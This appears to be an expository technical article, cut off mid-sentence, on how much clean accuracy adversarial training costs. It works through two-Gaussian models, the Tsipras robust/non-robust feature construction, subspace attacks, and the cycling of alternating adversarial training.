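# The Accuracy Cost of Adversarial Training in Simple Gaussian Models: Whole-Input and Subspace Attacks Compared

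## Adversarial training and three meanings of excess risk

Adversarial training fits a classifier (a program that assigns each input one of a few labels) so that small, deliberately harmful changes to an input do not change the label it assigns. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's settings to minimise the number or severity of its mistakes on a set of examples. Adversarial training does the same after altering each example in the most damaging way allowed by a fixed limit on the size of the change. It is one of the most reliable defences against such tampering, but it usually makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs.

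*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 186 adversarially trained image classifiers on untouched images with that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a related design. The average shortfall ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four test settings, or from 4.0 to 14.0 when counting only exact matches of design. The most robust network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, labels 93.6% of untouched images correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones. The shortfalls on untouched images mix several causes, since the paired networks can also differ in training data and recipe, and all of them learned from a finite sample. These causes can be separated in models built from Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, because the error of each classifier can be calculated exactly.

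### A perturbed image

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Each image has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses the label from the sign of the total. It misclassifies 1.6% of images. When an attacker shifts every pixel up or down by 0.25, choosing the direction that moves the total towards the wrong label, the error rate rises to 99%.

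A person can still read the digits easily because nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank paper. The pattern of shifts doesn't resemble the difference between a 3 and a 7. The attack works because all 784 small shifts move the total in the same direction, together changing it by 0.25 × 784 = 196 times the average size of a weight. The effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out. Deep networks have the same weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, assigned to a photograph by shifting its pixels by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

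### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of such pairs. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, or in practice over the training examples. $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the classifier, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $S$ is the set of perturbations the attacker can use. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the $\delta$ that gives the highest loss for a fixed classifier and input. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses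 $\theta$ to make the average worst-case loss as small as possible.

For a neural network, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest point of the allowed set if the step left it, and repeats. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the search misses little. Because PGD could still miss a stronger attack, the robust accuracy it measures is strictly an upper bound.

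The set $S$ is usually a ball, the set of all perturbations whose size is at most the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. The two most common measures of size are the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary length, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$. The same perturbation can have different sizes in the two norms, so a radius is meaningful only when the norm is specified. For example, the attack on the 3s and 7s has ℓ∞ size 0.25 but ℓ2 size $0.25\times\sqrt{784}=7$, whereas a change of 0.25 to one pixel has size 0.25 in both.

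### Clean, robust and boundary error

Write $f(x)$ for the label that a classifier $f$ assigns to $x$. Its clean error is the chance of a mistake on an unperturbed input, and its robust error is the chance that some allowed perturbation produces a mistake:

$$R_0(f)=\Pr\big(f(x)\neq y\big),\qquad R_\varepsilon(f)=\Pr\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some } \delta\in S\big)$$

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the second quantity in two:

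$$R_\varepsilon(f)=R_0(f)+B_\varepsilon(f)$$

The boundary error $B_\varepsilon(f)$ is the chance that the classifier labels the input correctly but some allowed perturbation flips the label. Such inputs lie within reach of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes. Robust error equals clean error plus boundary error whenever the attacker is allowed to leave the input unchanged, because every clean mistake is then also a robust mistake, and every other robust mistake starts from a correctly labelled input. For the 3s and 7s, the clean error is 1.6% and the boundary error is 97.4%.

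### The two-Gaussian model

Most of the exact results come from one model of the data. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and given $y$, the input follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, written $x\sim N(y\mu,\Sigma)$. The covariance matrix describes how much each coordinate varies and how much pairs of coordinates vary together.

In two dimensions, the data form two identical oval clouds of points, one centred at $\mu$ and the other at $-\mu$. If each coordinate has variance 2.5 and the covariance between the two is 1.5, the ovals lean at 45 degrees. The variance is 4 along the long axis, (1, 1), and 1 along the short axis, (1, −1). These axes are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the directions that multiplication by $\Sigma$ stretches without turning. The stretch factors, 4 and 1, are the eigenvalues, and each equals the variance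 along its axis. Principal components are the same eigenvectors in order of decreasing eigenvalue $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, so the first principal component here is the long axis.

The "principal components of the data" depend on whether the two classes are pooled. $\Sigma$ describes the spread within one class. Pooling the classes without their labels gives $\Sigma+\mu\mu^\top$, which adds the spread between them. Suppose the within-class variance is 4 along the long axis and 1 along the short axis, and $\mu$ lies on the short axis at distance 2 from the origin. The pooled variance along the short axis is then 1 + 4 = 5, which exceeds the 4 along the long axis, so the first principal component turns 90 degrees to point from one class to the other. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) bases its attacks on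 the within-class components, and $\lambda_i$ means an eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ from here on.

Theorists like this setting mainly because the inner maximisation stops being a search. A linear classifier labels $x$ by the sign of $w^\top x$, where $w$ is a vector of weights. Take any loss that falls as the margin $y\,w^\top x$ grows. The attacker's best move is to cut the margin as far as possible, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, use Hölder's inequality to show how far that is:

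$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(-y\,w^\top\delta\big)=\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

The dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the Euclidean length $\|w\|_2$ for an ℓ2 attack budget and the sum of absolute weights $\sum_i|w_i|$ for an ℓ∞ budget. The min-max problem becomes a plain minimisation with $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ subtracted from every margin.

The Gaussian assumption then does the rest. The margin is itself Gaussian, with mean $w^\top\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$, so the robust error of any linear classifier is a single evaluation of the standard normal distribution function $\Phi$:

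$$R_\varepsilon(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_*-w^\top\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the clean error. For example, suppose $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the mean has length 1, the weights are $w=\mu$ and the ℓ2 radius is 0.5. The clean error is then $\Phi(-1)$ = 15.9% and the robust error is $\Phi(-0.5)$ = 30.9%, so the boundary error is 15.0%. In this model, the classifier with the lowest robust error is linear, so it is enough to consider linear classifiers.

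The formula shows that clean difficulty is a poor guide to robust difficulty. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) compares two problems with spherical Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions and an ℓ∞ radius of $6/\sqrt d$. One has the mean (6, 0, …, 0), and the other has a mean of the same length with every coordinate equal to $6/\sqrt d$. The best clean error is $\Phi(-6)$ in both, about one in a billion. With $d$ = 10,000 the radius is 0.06. When the mean is spread evenly, the attacker can shift every coordinate by 0.06, which removes the difference between the classes, so no classifier beats guessing. The same attacker can only reduce the one useful coordinate of the concentrated mean from 6 to 5.94.

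Photographs do not follow a two-Gaussian distribution. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) defend the model as simple enough to build intuition, and add that Gaussians approximate many datasets well. Its best-supported use is probably narrower, which is to rule out some explanations for a loss of accuracy. Because the distribution is known and the optimum is computed exactly, small samples, weak optimisers and badly chosen networks cannot cause any loss that appears in this model.

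### Three quantities, one name

Researchers in this field use "excess risk", or something close to it, for at least three different subtractions.

Xiao and colleagues hold a classifier fixed and subtract its loss on clean inputs from its loss on attacked ones. This is the added loss under attack:

$$A(f)=L_\varepsilon(f)-L_0(f)$$

where $L_0$ and $L_\varepsilon$ are the average losses without and with the attacker. If the loss simply counts mistakes, $A(f)$ is the boundary error. Xiao and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood instead, a loss with no upper limit, so their values are not percentages of anything.

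Dan and colleagues ask how much a classifier $\hat f_n$ loses by having learned from only $n$ samples. Their excess risk is the estimation excess risk:

$$E(\hat f_n)=R_\varepsilon(\hat f_n)-R_\varepsilon^*$$

with $R_\varepsilon^*$ the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach.

The clean-accuracy cost is what people usually have in mind when they complain about adversarial training. It is the clean error of the robustly trained classifier minus the lowest clean error possible:

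$$C(f)=R_0(f)-R_0^*$$

In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) call this the gap and compute it for the robust Bayes classifier, which has the lowest robust error when the distribution is known. They also define a finite-sample gap, which subtracts the clean error of an ordinary classifier trained on the same $n$ examples. The finite-sample gap can be negative because, as Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi note, the adversarially trained model sometimes has better clean accuracy when there is very little data. The shortfalls Bunzel reports are closer to the finite-sample gap, since they are also measured against a trained network rather than a theoretical best.

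Three small cases pull the quantities apart, with mistakes as the loss and all figures in percentage points.

| Case | Added loss | Estimation excess risk | Clean-accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussian classes, best robust rule | 15.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same classes, rule "always +1" | 0 | 19.1 | 34.1 |
| Alternating stripes, best robust rule | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The first row is the example worked out above. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for balanced, round classes and an ℓ2 attacker, the best clean rule is also the best robust rule, so robustness does not reduce clean accuracy even though the attacker nearly doubles the error. In the second row, the learner has seen three examples, all labeled +1, and always predicts +1. (With balanced classes, three labels all match with probability 1/4 and are all +1 with probability 1/8.) No perturbation can change a constant prediction, so the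 added loss is zero, even though the classifier does no better than guessing.

The third row is a toy problem from Zhang and colleagues. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width $\varepsilon$. The best clean rule follows the stripes and has zero clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the opposite label. A constant rule has clean and robust error of 50% each, and no rule has lower robust error.

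For a single classifier the three quantities obey a simple relation, which follows from the split of robust error into clean and boundary error:

$$E(f)=A(f)+C(f)-\big(R_\varepsilon^*-R_0^*\big)$$

The term in brackets depends only on the data and the attacker. In the second row it is 15.0, so 0 + 34.1 − 15.0 gives the 19.1. Some theorems bound a different combination, such as the main guarantee in Zhang and colleagues, which concerns $R_\varepsilon(f)-R_0^*$, or $A(f)+C(f)$. If this sum is small, both terms are small, but a large sum does not show which term is responsible.

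Confusing these meanings can make a result sound better or worse than it is. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified transformer, the network design behind language models, that reads labelled examples and then classifies a new input. Its "excess error" is the estimation kind, and it shrinks to zero as the number of training tasks and examples grows. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even with unlimited data. This loss is the clean-accuracy cost, so it can remain when the excess error is zero.

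### Where the attacker may move

So far we have assumed a whole-input attack, in which $\delta$ may point in any direction as long as its size is at most $\varepsilon$. Xiao and colleagues define two narrower kinds of attack.

A subspace attack moves the input only along chosen directions, typically the top $q$ principal components:

$$x'=x+U_q z,\qquad \|z\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

The columns of $U_q$ are the first $q$ eigenvectors, and $z$ gives how far the attacker moves along each. Setting $q=d$ recovers the whole-input ℓ2 attack. The reduction in a linear classifier's margin still has a closed form, $\varepsilon\|U_q^\top w\|_2$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the length of the part of $w$ that lies in the subspace. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) treats a softer variant in which a matrix lets the attacker move farther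 in some directions than in others.

A latent-space attack goes through a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic inputs from short codes. An encoder $I$ turns the input into a code, the attacker perturbs the code, and a generator $G$ turns it back into an input:

$$x'=G\big(I(x)+z\big),\qquad \|z\|\le\varepsilon$$

The radius now measures distance between codes, so $x'$ may lie far from $x$, and this $\varepsilon$ is not comparable with one measured in pixels. Unless the generator reconstructs inputs perfectly, $z=0$ does not return the original input. The attacker can then no longer leave the input unchanged, so the split into clean and boundary error can fail.

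Xiao and colleagues intend both as stand-ins for on-manifold attacks, which move an input along the low-dimensional surface that natural data lie near. Off-manifold attacks move the input away from that surface.

At equal radius, a subspace attacker has a subset of the whole-input attacker's options, so any fixed classifier's robust error is the same or lower under the subspace attack. But training against the subspace attack is not guaranteed to lose the same or less clean accuracy. For round, balanced classes, training against the whole-input ℓ2 attack loses no clean accuracy, so training against a confined attack can at best match it. Protection against one attack may also fail to carry over to the other. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues found that a network trained against latent-space attacks kept 3.21% accuracy under ordinary PGD, and one trained against ordinary PGD kept 8.51% under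 the latent-space version. For a confined attack, we therefore need to determine whether training against it loses less clean accuracy than training against a whole-input attack, and how much protection is lost in the remaining directions.

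## One reliable feature and many weak ones

Robust training loses no clean accuracy for two round, balanced Gaussian classes and an ℓ2 attacker. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem that is almost as simple but where a loss is unavoidable. The label is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one feature that is usually right and $d$ independent features that are each nearly useless:

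$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim N(\eta y,1)$$

For $p=0.95$, $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta=3/\sqrt d=0.03$, the sign of $x_1$ matches the label 95% of the time, and the sign of any single weak feature matches it 51.2% of the time.

The average of the weak features predicts $y$ far better than $x_1$ does. It has mean $\eta y$ and variance $1/d$, because the small shifts all point the same way while the noise in different features mostly cancels. Its sign therefore matches $y$ with probability $\Phi(\eta\sqrt d)=\Phi(3)$, or 99.87%.

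An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of $2\eta=0.06$ can subtract $2\eta y$ from every weak feature. Each one then follows $N(-\eta y,1)$, its distribution in the opposite class, and the accuracy of the averaging rule falls to $\Phi(-3)$, or 0.13%. The same attacker cannot change the sign of $x_1$, which would take a radius of 1. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

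### High clean accuracy caps robust accuracy

A cleverer classifier cannot escape this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if any classifier at all has clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, then for $\varepsilon\ge2\eta$

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so robust accuracy is at most 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy and at most 76% for one with 96% clean accuracy.

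The proof needs only the attacker described above, who reverses the weak features and leaves $x_1$ alone. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the classifier gives the opposite label when $x_1$ and the weak features both come from the same label. Let $\beta$ be the chance that it sides with $x_1$ when they come from different labels. On clean data the weak features always come from the true label, and $x_1$ agrees with them with probability $p$. Under attack they always come from the wrong label, so $x_1$ disagrees with them with probability $p$. This gives

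$$\text{clean error}=p\alpha+(1-p)\beta,\qquad \text{attacked accuracy}=(1-p)\alpha+p\beta$$

Multiplying the clean error by $p/(1-p)$ gives at least the attacked accuracy whenever $p\ge\tfrac12$, which is the theorem.

On clean data, $x_1$ is wrong 5% of the time, so a classifier with a total error of 1% can side with $x_1$ in at most a fifth of those cases. The attacker makes the weak features disagree with $x_1$ in the same way 95% of the time, but now $x_1$ is right. The classifier still sides with $x_1$ in at most a fifth of these cases, so $x_1$ leads it to the right answer at most 19% of the time.

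Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy. This limit meets the cap at $\delta=1-p$, where both accuracies equal $p$. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ reaches that point, so it is the robust Bayes classifier, the one with the highest possible robust accuracy. Combining all the features gives the lowest possible clean error, 0.05%, so using $x_1$ alone lowers clean accuracy by 4.95 percentage points.

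### The cost at smaller radii

The theorem starts at $2\eta$, but the cost does not. At a radius of $\eta$ the attacker can already shift every weak feature to mean zero, which leaves no information about the label in them, and no classifier can then beat $p$. Below $\eta$ the robust Bayes classifier combines both sources:

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\!\Big(\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\,\operatorname{sign}(x_1)+2(\eta-\varepsilon)\sum_{i\ge2}x_i\Big)$$

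This rule is the best response to an attacker who subtracts $\varepsilon y$ from each weak feature. That attack is also the most damaging one against this rule, so no other rule has lower robust error. The rule's accuracies in the running example are as follows.

| ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean-accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95 | 99.95 | 0 |
| 0.5η | 99.89 | 97.87 | 0.06 |
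| 0.75η | 99.25 | 95.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.9η | 95.14 | 95.00 | 4.81 |
| η or more (below 1) | 95.00 | 95.00 | 4.95 |

Most of the accuracy lost to adversarial training is lost between 0.75η and 0.9η. In that range, the attacker has removed most of the weak features' usefulness, and they stop outweighing $x_1$ in the best robust rule.

### Attacking only some of the weak features

Now suppose the attacker can still shift a feature by $2\eta$, but can reach only $k$ of the $d$ weak features. This is a subspace attack in which the subspace consists of $k$ coordinate axes. After the attack, $k$ features have mean $-\eta y$ and the other $d-k$ still have mean $\eta y$. Multiplied by $y$, their average has mean

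$$\frac{(d-k)\eta-k\eta}{d}=\eta\Big(1-\frac{2k}{d}\Big)$$

The standard deviation is still $1/\sqrt d$, so the accuracy of the averaging rule is $\Phi\big(\eta\sqrt d\,(1-2k/d)\big)$. The accuracy is $\Phi(1.5)$, about 93%, when the attacker attacks a quarter of the features. It falls to 50% when half are attacked and to 0.13% when all are.

For a general radius $\varepsilon$, the signal is $\sqrt d\,(\eta-\varepsilon k/d)$, so the attack affects it only through the product $\varepsilon k$. Shifting a quarter of the features by $2\eta$ reduces the signal as much as shifting all of them by $\eta/2$. The radius is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength unless one also knows how much of the classifier's total weight the attacker can reach.

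If the defender knows which features are exposed, robustness requires almost no loss of accuracy. Dropping the exposed quarter of the weak features and averaging the rest gives an accuracy of $\Phi(3\sqrt{0.75})$, or 99.5%, with or without the attack. Dropping the exposed features is more accurate than relying on $x_1$ until the attacker reaches about 70% of the weak features. But if the attacker can shift every feature by $2\eta$, the rule that drops only a quarter of the weak features is 0.5% accurate.

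The number of dimensions in the subspace is a misleading guide to the damage, though. The full attack on all 10,000 weak features moves every input along a single line, the direction in which all the weak features rise or fall together, so a one-dimensional subspace attack along that line does the same damage. An attacker can find the line with principal components only by pooling the classes. Within each class, the variance is 1 in every direction among the weak features, but pooling raises the variance along this line to $1+d\eta^2=10$.

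### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) turned the contrast between $x_1$ and the weak features into general definitions. A feature is any function $g(x)$ that returns a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)]$ is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after the attacker has made $y\,g(x)$ as small as possible for each input. A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition.

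In the running example, $x_1$ has usefulness $2p-1=0.90$. The scaled average of the weak features has usefulness $3/\sqrt{10}=0.95$, so ordinary training should favor it. The attack at radius $2\eta$ lowers the average's usefulness to $-0.95$, while that of $x_1$ stays at or above 0.84.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the radius. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. (The published test figures for the adversarially trained classifier, 70.05% clean and 74.65% robust, cannot both be right, because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.)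 Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training, which fits the model well.

Ilyas and colleagues studied deep networks using two altered versions of CIFAR-10. In one, they tried to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. In the other, they perturbed each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it some other class, and relabelled it as that class. People would call nearly all of these labels wrong, yet a network trained on them did well on unaltered test images. It must have learned from the perturbations, so at least some of them contain patterns that help to classify real photographs.

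The second experiment is more convincing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the first experiment and measured only 2.0% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. It also distinguishes attacks that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not use those features directly. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that both kinds can exist.

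### Is the conflict built in?

Tsipras and colleagues chose a distribution in which the best evidence is also the easiest to tamper with, and a radius large enough to reverse it. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that real images differ from this distribution because their classes are well separated. On CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, while attacks typically use a radius of 0.031. They also prove that if all inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class has perfect clean and robust accuracy at radius $r$. They attribute the accuracy loss seen in practice to training methods that generalise badly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.84% of training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images.

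The theorem is sound, but the measured distances are weak evidence that it applies. Data from the Tsipras model would pass the same test, because high-dimensional noise keeps the sampled points far apart even though the two distributions overlap everywhere. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features, even the closest pair with opposite labels almost certainly differs by more than 4 in some coordinate, over thirty times the 0.12 needed for a radius of 0.06. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a sample cannot guarantee that the underlying distribution is separated.

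The Tsipras theorem is also compatible with a newer result. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that with a rich enough family of classifiers, the robust decision boundary lies within a distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon$ of the best clean one. The paper contrasts this with earlier incompatibility results for simple families, but the Tsipras bound covers every classifier, however complex. The two results are compatible because the newer one describes how the displacement shrinks with the radius, whereas the Tsipras bound fixes the radius at twice the weak features' mean. In the running example, too, the loss in accuracy almost vanishes when the radius is half of $\eta$.

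Another objection concerns which answer counts as correct after an attack. Suppose $x_1$ is right and the attacker has reversed the weak features. An observer who knows the clean distribution, but not that the input was altered, would typically favour the wrong label by more than 3 million to one. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) calls the trade-off in such cases an "illusion", because the perturbation has changed the true label and should not count as adversarial. Under its modified definition, the trade-off disappears. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) describes two conventions for judging the classifier's answer, either against the correct label of the altered input or against the label of the original.

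Whether the original label is the right standard for a changed input depends on the application. A spam message is still spam after the spammer rewords it, so the original label is the right standard and the loss of accuracy is real. But if the change turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, it makes little sense to keep the label 3.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, object to using one fixed radius everywhere. They prove that the loss of clean accuracy is at most the share of inputs that lie within the radius of the best clean classifier's boundary. In the Tsipras model at $2\eta$, almost every input lies that close, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. They also construct perfectly separated data on which a slightly larger radius makes the best clean and best robust classifiers disagree on half of all inputs. They propose giving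 each training example its own radius, for instance half the distance to the nearest example with a different label. This is sensible in low dimensions but would fail badly in the Tsipras model, because those distances exceed 4 and the radii would therefore exceed 2, enough to flip even $x_1$.

### Alternating training can cycle

Even when a good robust classifier exists, training has to find it. Tsipras and colleagues show that a linear classifier trained on the worst-case loss ends up with zero weight on the weak features, as it should. Their loss includes a formula for the attacker's best perturbation, so the attack adjusts whenever the weights change. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, instead studied training in which the attacker and the trainer take turns. The attacker perturbs the data against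 the current classifier, the trainer fits a new classifier to the perturbed data, which stay fixed during the fit, and the two steps repeat.

At radius $2\eta$, the weights on the weak features keep changing sign. When they are positive, the attacker moves the features' means from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The perturbed features now predict the opposite label, so the trainer gives them negative weights. The attacker then shifts the means to $3\eta y$, and the trainer makes the weights positive again. Because the attack depends only on the signs of the weights, the trainer alternates between the same two datasets, and the process repeats every two rounds. Balcan and colleagues prove non-convergence for weak features of almost any distribution, if there are enough of them and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

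The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. The attacker shifts each weak feature's mean exactly to zero, so the trainer can learn nothing from the weak features. The trainer gives them zero weight, so the attacker gains nothing by shifting them further. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has this same classifier, which puts no weight on any feature whose mean is within the attacker's radius.

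In a simulation with $p=0.7$ and about 2,000 weak features, alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Minimising the worst-case loss directly gave 70% on both measures. On handwritten 0s and 1s at a radius of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% for alternating training and 80% for the direct method. This gap depended on how fully the trainer fitted each batch of attacks. With one gradient step per round, the two methods performed about equally well, and adding a second step lowered alternating training's robust accuracy by 10 points. Adversarial training of neural networks usually recomputes the attack at every step, so this failure is probably less of a danger there than one would expect from the theorem alone.

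## Two Gaussian classes with known parameters

In the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues found, the attacker shifts the class means and the classifier is the best response to the shifted data. The same pair of strategies solves the two-Gaussian model exactly for both whole-input and subspace attacks. This section assumes that the learner knows $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. A learner that has to estimate them from $n$ samples can only approach the results below, at rates that Dan and colleagues derived.

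### The best classifier against a subspace attack

Let $P$ be the matrix that projects a vector onto the attacker's subspace. For the top $q$ principal components $P=U_qU_q^\top$, and for a whole-input ℓ2 attack $P=I$. The attack cuts a linear classifier's margin by $\varepsilon\|Pw\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary length, so the earlier formula for robust error becomes

$$R_{\varepsilon}(w)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^\top\mu-\varepsilon\|Pw\|}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

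The weights that minimise it are

$$w^*=(\Sigma+\tau P)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{with }\tau\ge0\text{ chosen so that }\tau\|Pw^*\|=\varepsilon$$

Kumano gives a self-contained proof for $P=I$ that also shows no nonlinear classifier does better. Almost the same proof works for any projection.

One attack moves every input by $-y\tau Pw^*$, a vector that lies in the subspace and has length $\varepsilon$. This shifts the class means from $\pm\mu$ to $\pm(\mu-\tau Pw^*)$, which equals $\pm\Sigma w^*$ by the definition of $w^*$.

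The attacked data are therefore two Gaussian classes with means $\pm\Sigma w^*$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For means $\pm m$, the weights $\Sigma^{-1}m$ give the lowest clean error, $\Phi(-\sqrt{m^\top\Sigma^{-1}m})$ (a textbook result). Here $m = \Sigma w^*$, so the weights are $w^*$ and the error is $\Phi(-\sqrt{w^{*\top}\Sigma w^*})$. No classifier of any kind has a lower error on these data, so none has a lower robust error.

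It remains to check that $w^*$ reaches this value when the attacker is free to choose the worst perturbation. Its mean margin after the attack is

$$w^{*\top}\mu-\varepsilon\|Pw^*\|=w^{*\top}(\Sigma+\tau P)w^*-\tau\|Pw^*\|^2=w^{*\top}\Sigma w^*$$

and the formula for robust error then gives the same value. The robust Bayes classifier is therefore linear, and a deep network with unlimited data could at best match it.

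Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, had earlier proved the whole-input result using optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. As Dobriban and colleagues describe it, that theorem allows any covariance and any closed, convex, symmetric set of perturbations that is "absorbing", meaning that scaling it up eventually covers every point of the input space. The perturbation set of a subspace attack isn't absorbing, because it stays within the subspace however much it is scaled, but the argument above doesn't need this condition.

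When the subspace consists of principal components, the best weight is $\mu_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$ on an attacked component and the ordinary weight, $\mu_i/\lambda_i$, on a protected one, where $\mu_i$ is the part of the mean along the $i$-th eigenvector. Kumano points out that the whole-input solution also solves a problem with no attacker, in which the goal is to make the margin large on average and low in variance, with a penalty of $\tau\|w\|^2/2$ for large weights. For a subspace attack the penalty becomes $\tau\|Pw\|^2/2$, so it applies only to the attacked directions.

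The equation for $\tau$ has a solution only when $\varepsilon<\|P\mu\|$. When $\varepsilon\ge\|P\mu\|$, the attacker can cancel the entire difference between the classes inside the subspace, so the best classifier ignores those components. If $P=I$, this means no classifier beats guessing. A subspace attack leaves the other components unchanged, so the robust and clean errors both stop rising at the error of the best classifier that uses only those components.

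Adversarial training of a linear classifier finds the direction $w^*$ if it has unlimited data and its loss falls strictly as the margin grows. Among weight vectors whose margins have the same standard deviation, the one with the highest mean margin after the attack has both the lowest robust error and the lowest loss. Dobriban and colleagues use this argument for round classes, and Kumano proves the whole-input result for general covariances and a family of smooth convex losses. The argument doesn't cover fitting the class distributions by likelihood, which is a different objective.

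### When the clean-accuracy cost is zero

When the classes are round ($\Sigma=\sigma^2I$), training against whole-input ℓ2 attacks does not lower clean accuracy at any radius below $\|\mu\|$. This follows from the formula for $w^*$, because the best robust weights, $\mu/(\sigma^2+\tau)$, are a positive multiple of the best clean weights, $\mu/\sigma^2$.

Subspace attacks break this. For round classes the best robust weights are proportional to

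$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|P\mu\|}\Big)P\mu+(I-P)\mu$$

which shrinks the part of the mean inside the subspace and leaves the rest alone. Suppose $\Sigma=I$, $\mu=(1,1)$, and the attacker can move only the first coordinate, by up to 0.5. The best robust weights are then in the ratio 0.5 to 1, and the clean error rises from 7.9% to 9.0%. Against a whole-input attack of the same radius, the best response shrinks both weights equally and the clean error stays at 7.9%.

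For whole-input attacks and general covariances, Kumano gives the exact condition. The cost is zero if $\mu$ has components along eigenvectors with only one eigenvalue between them. It is positive, at every radius between 0 and $\|\mu\|$, as soon as at least two distinct eigenvalues are involved. The reason is that robust training multiplies the ordinary weight on component $i$ by

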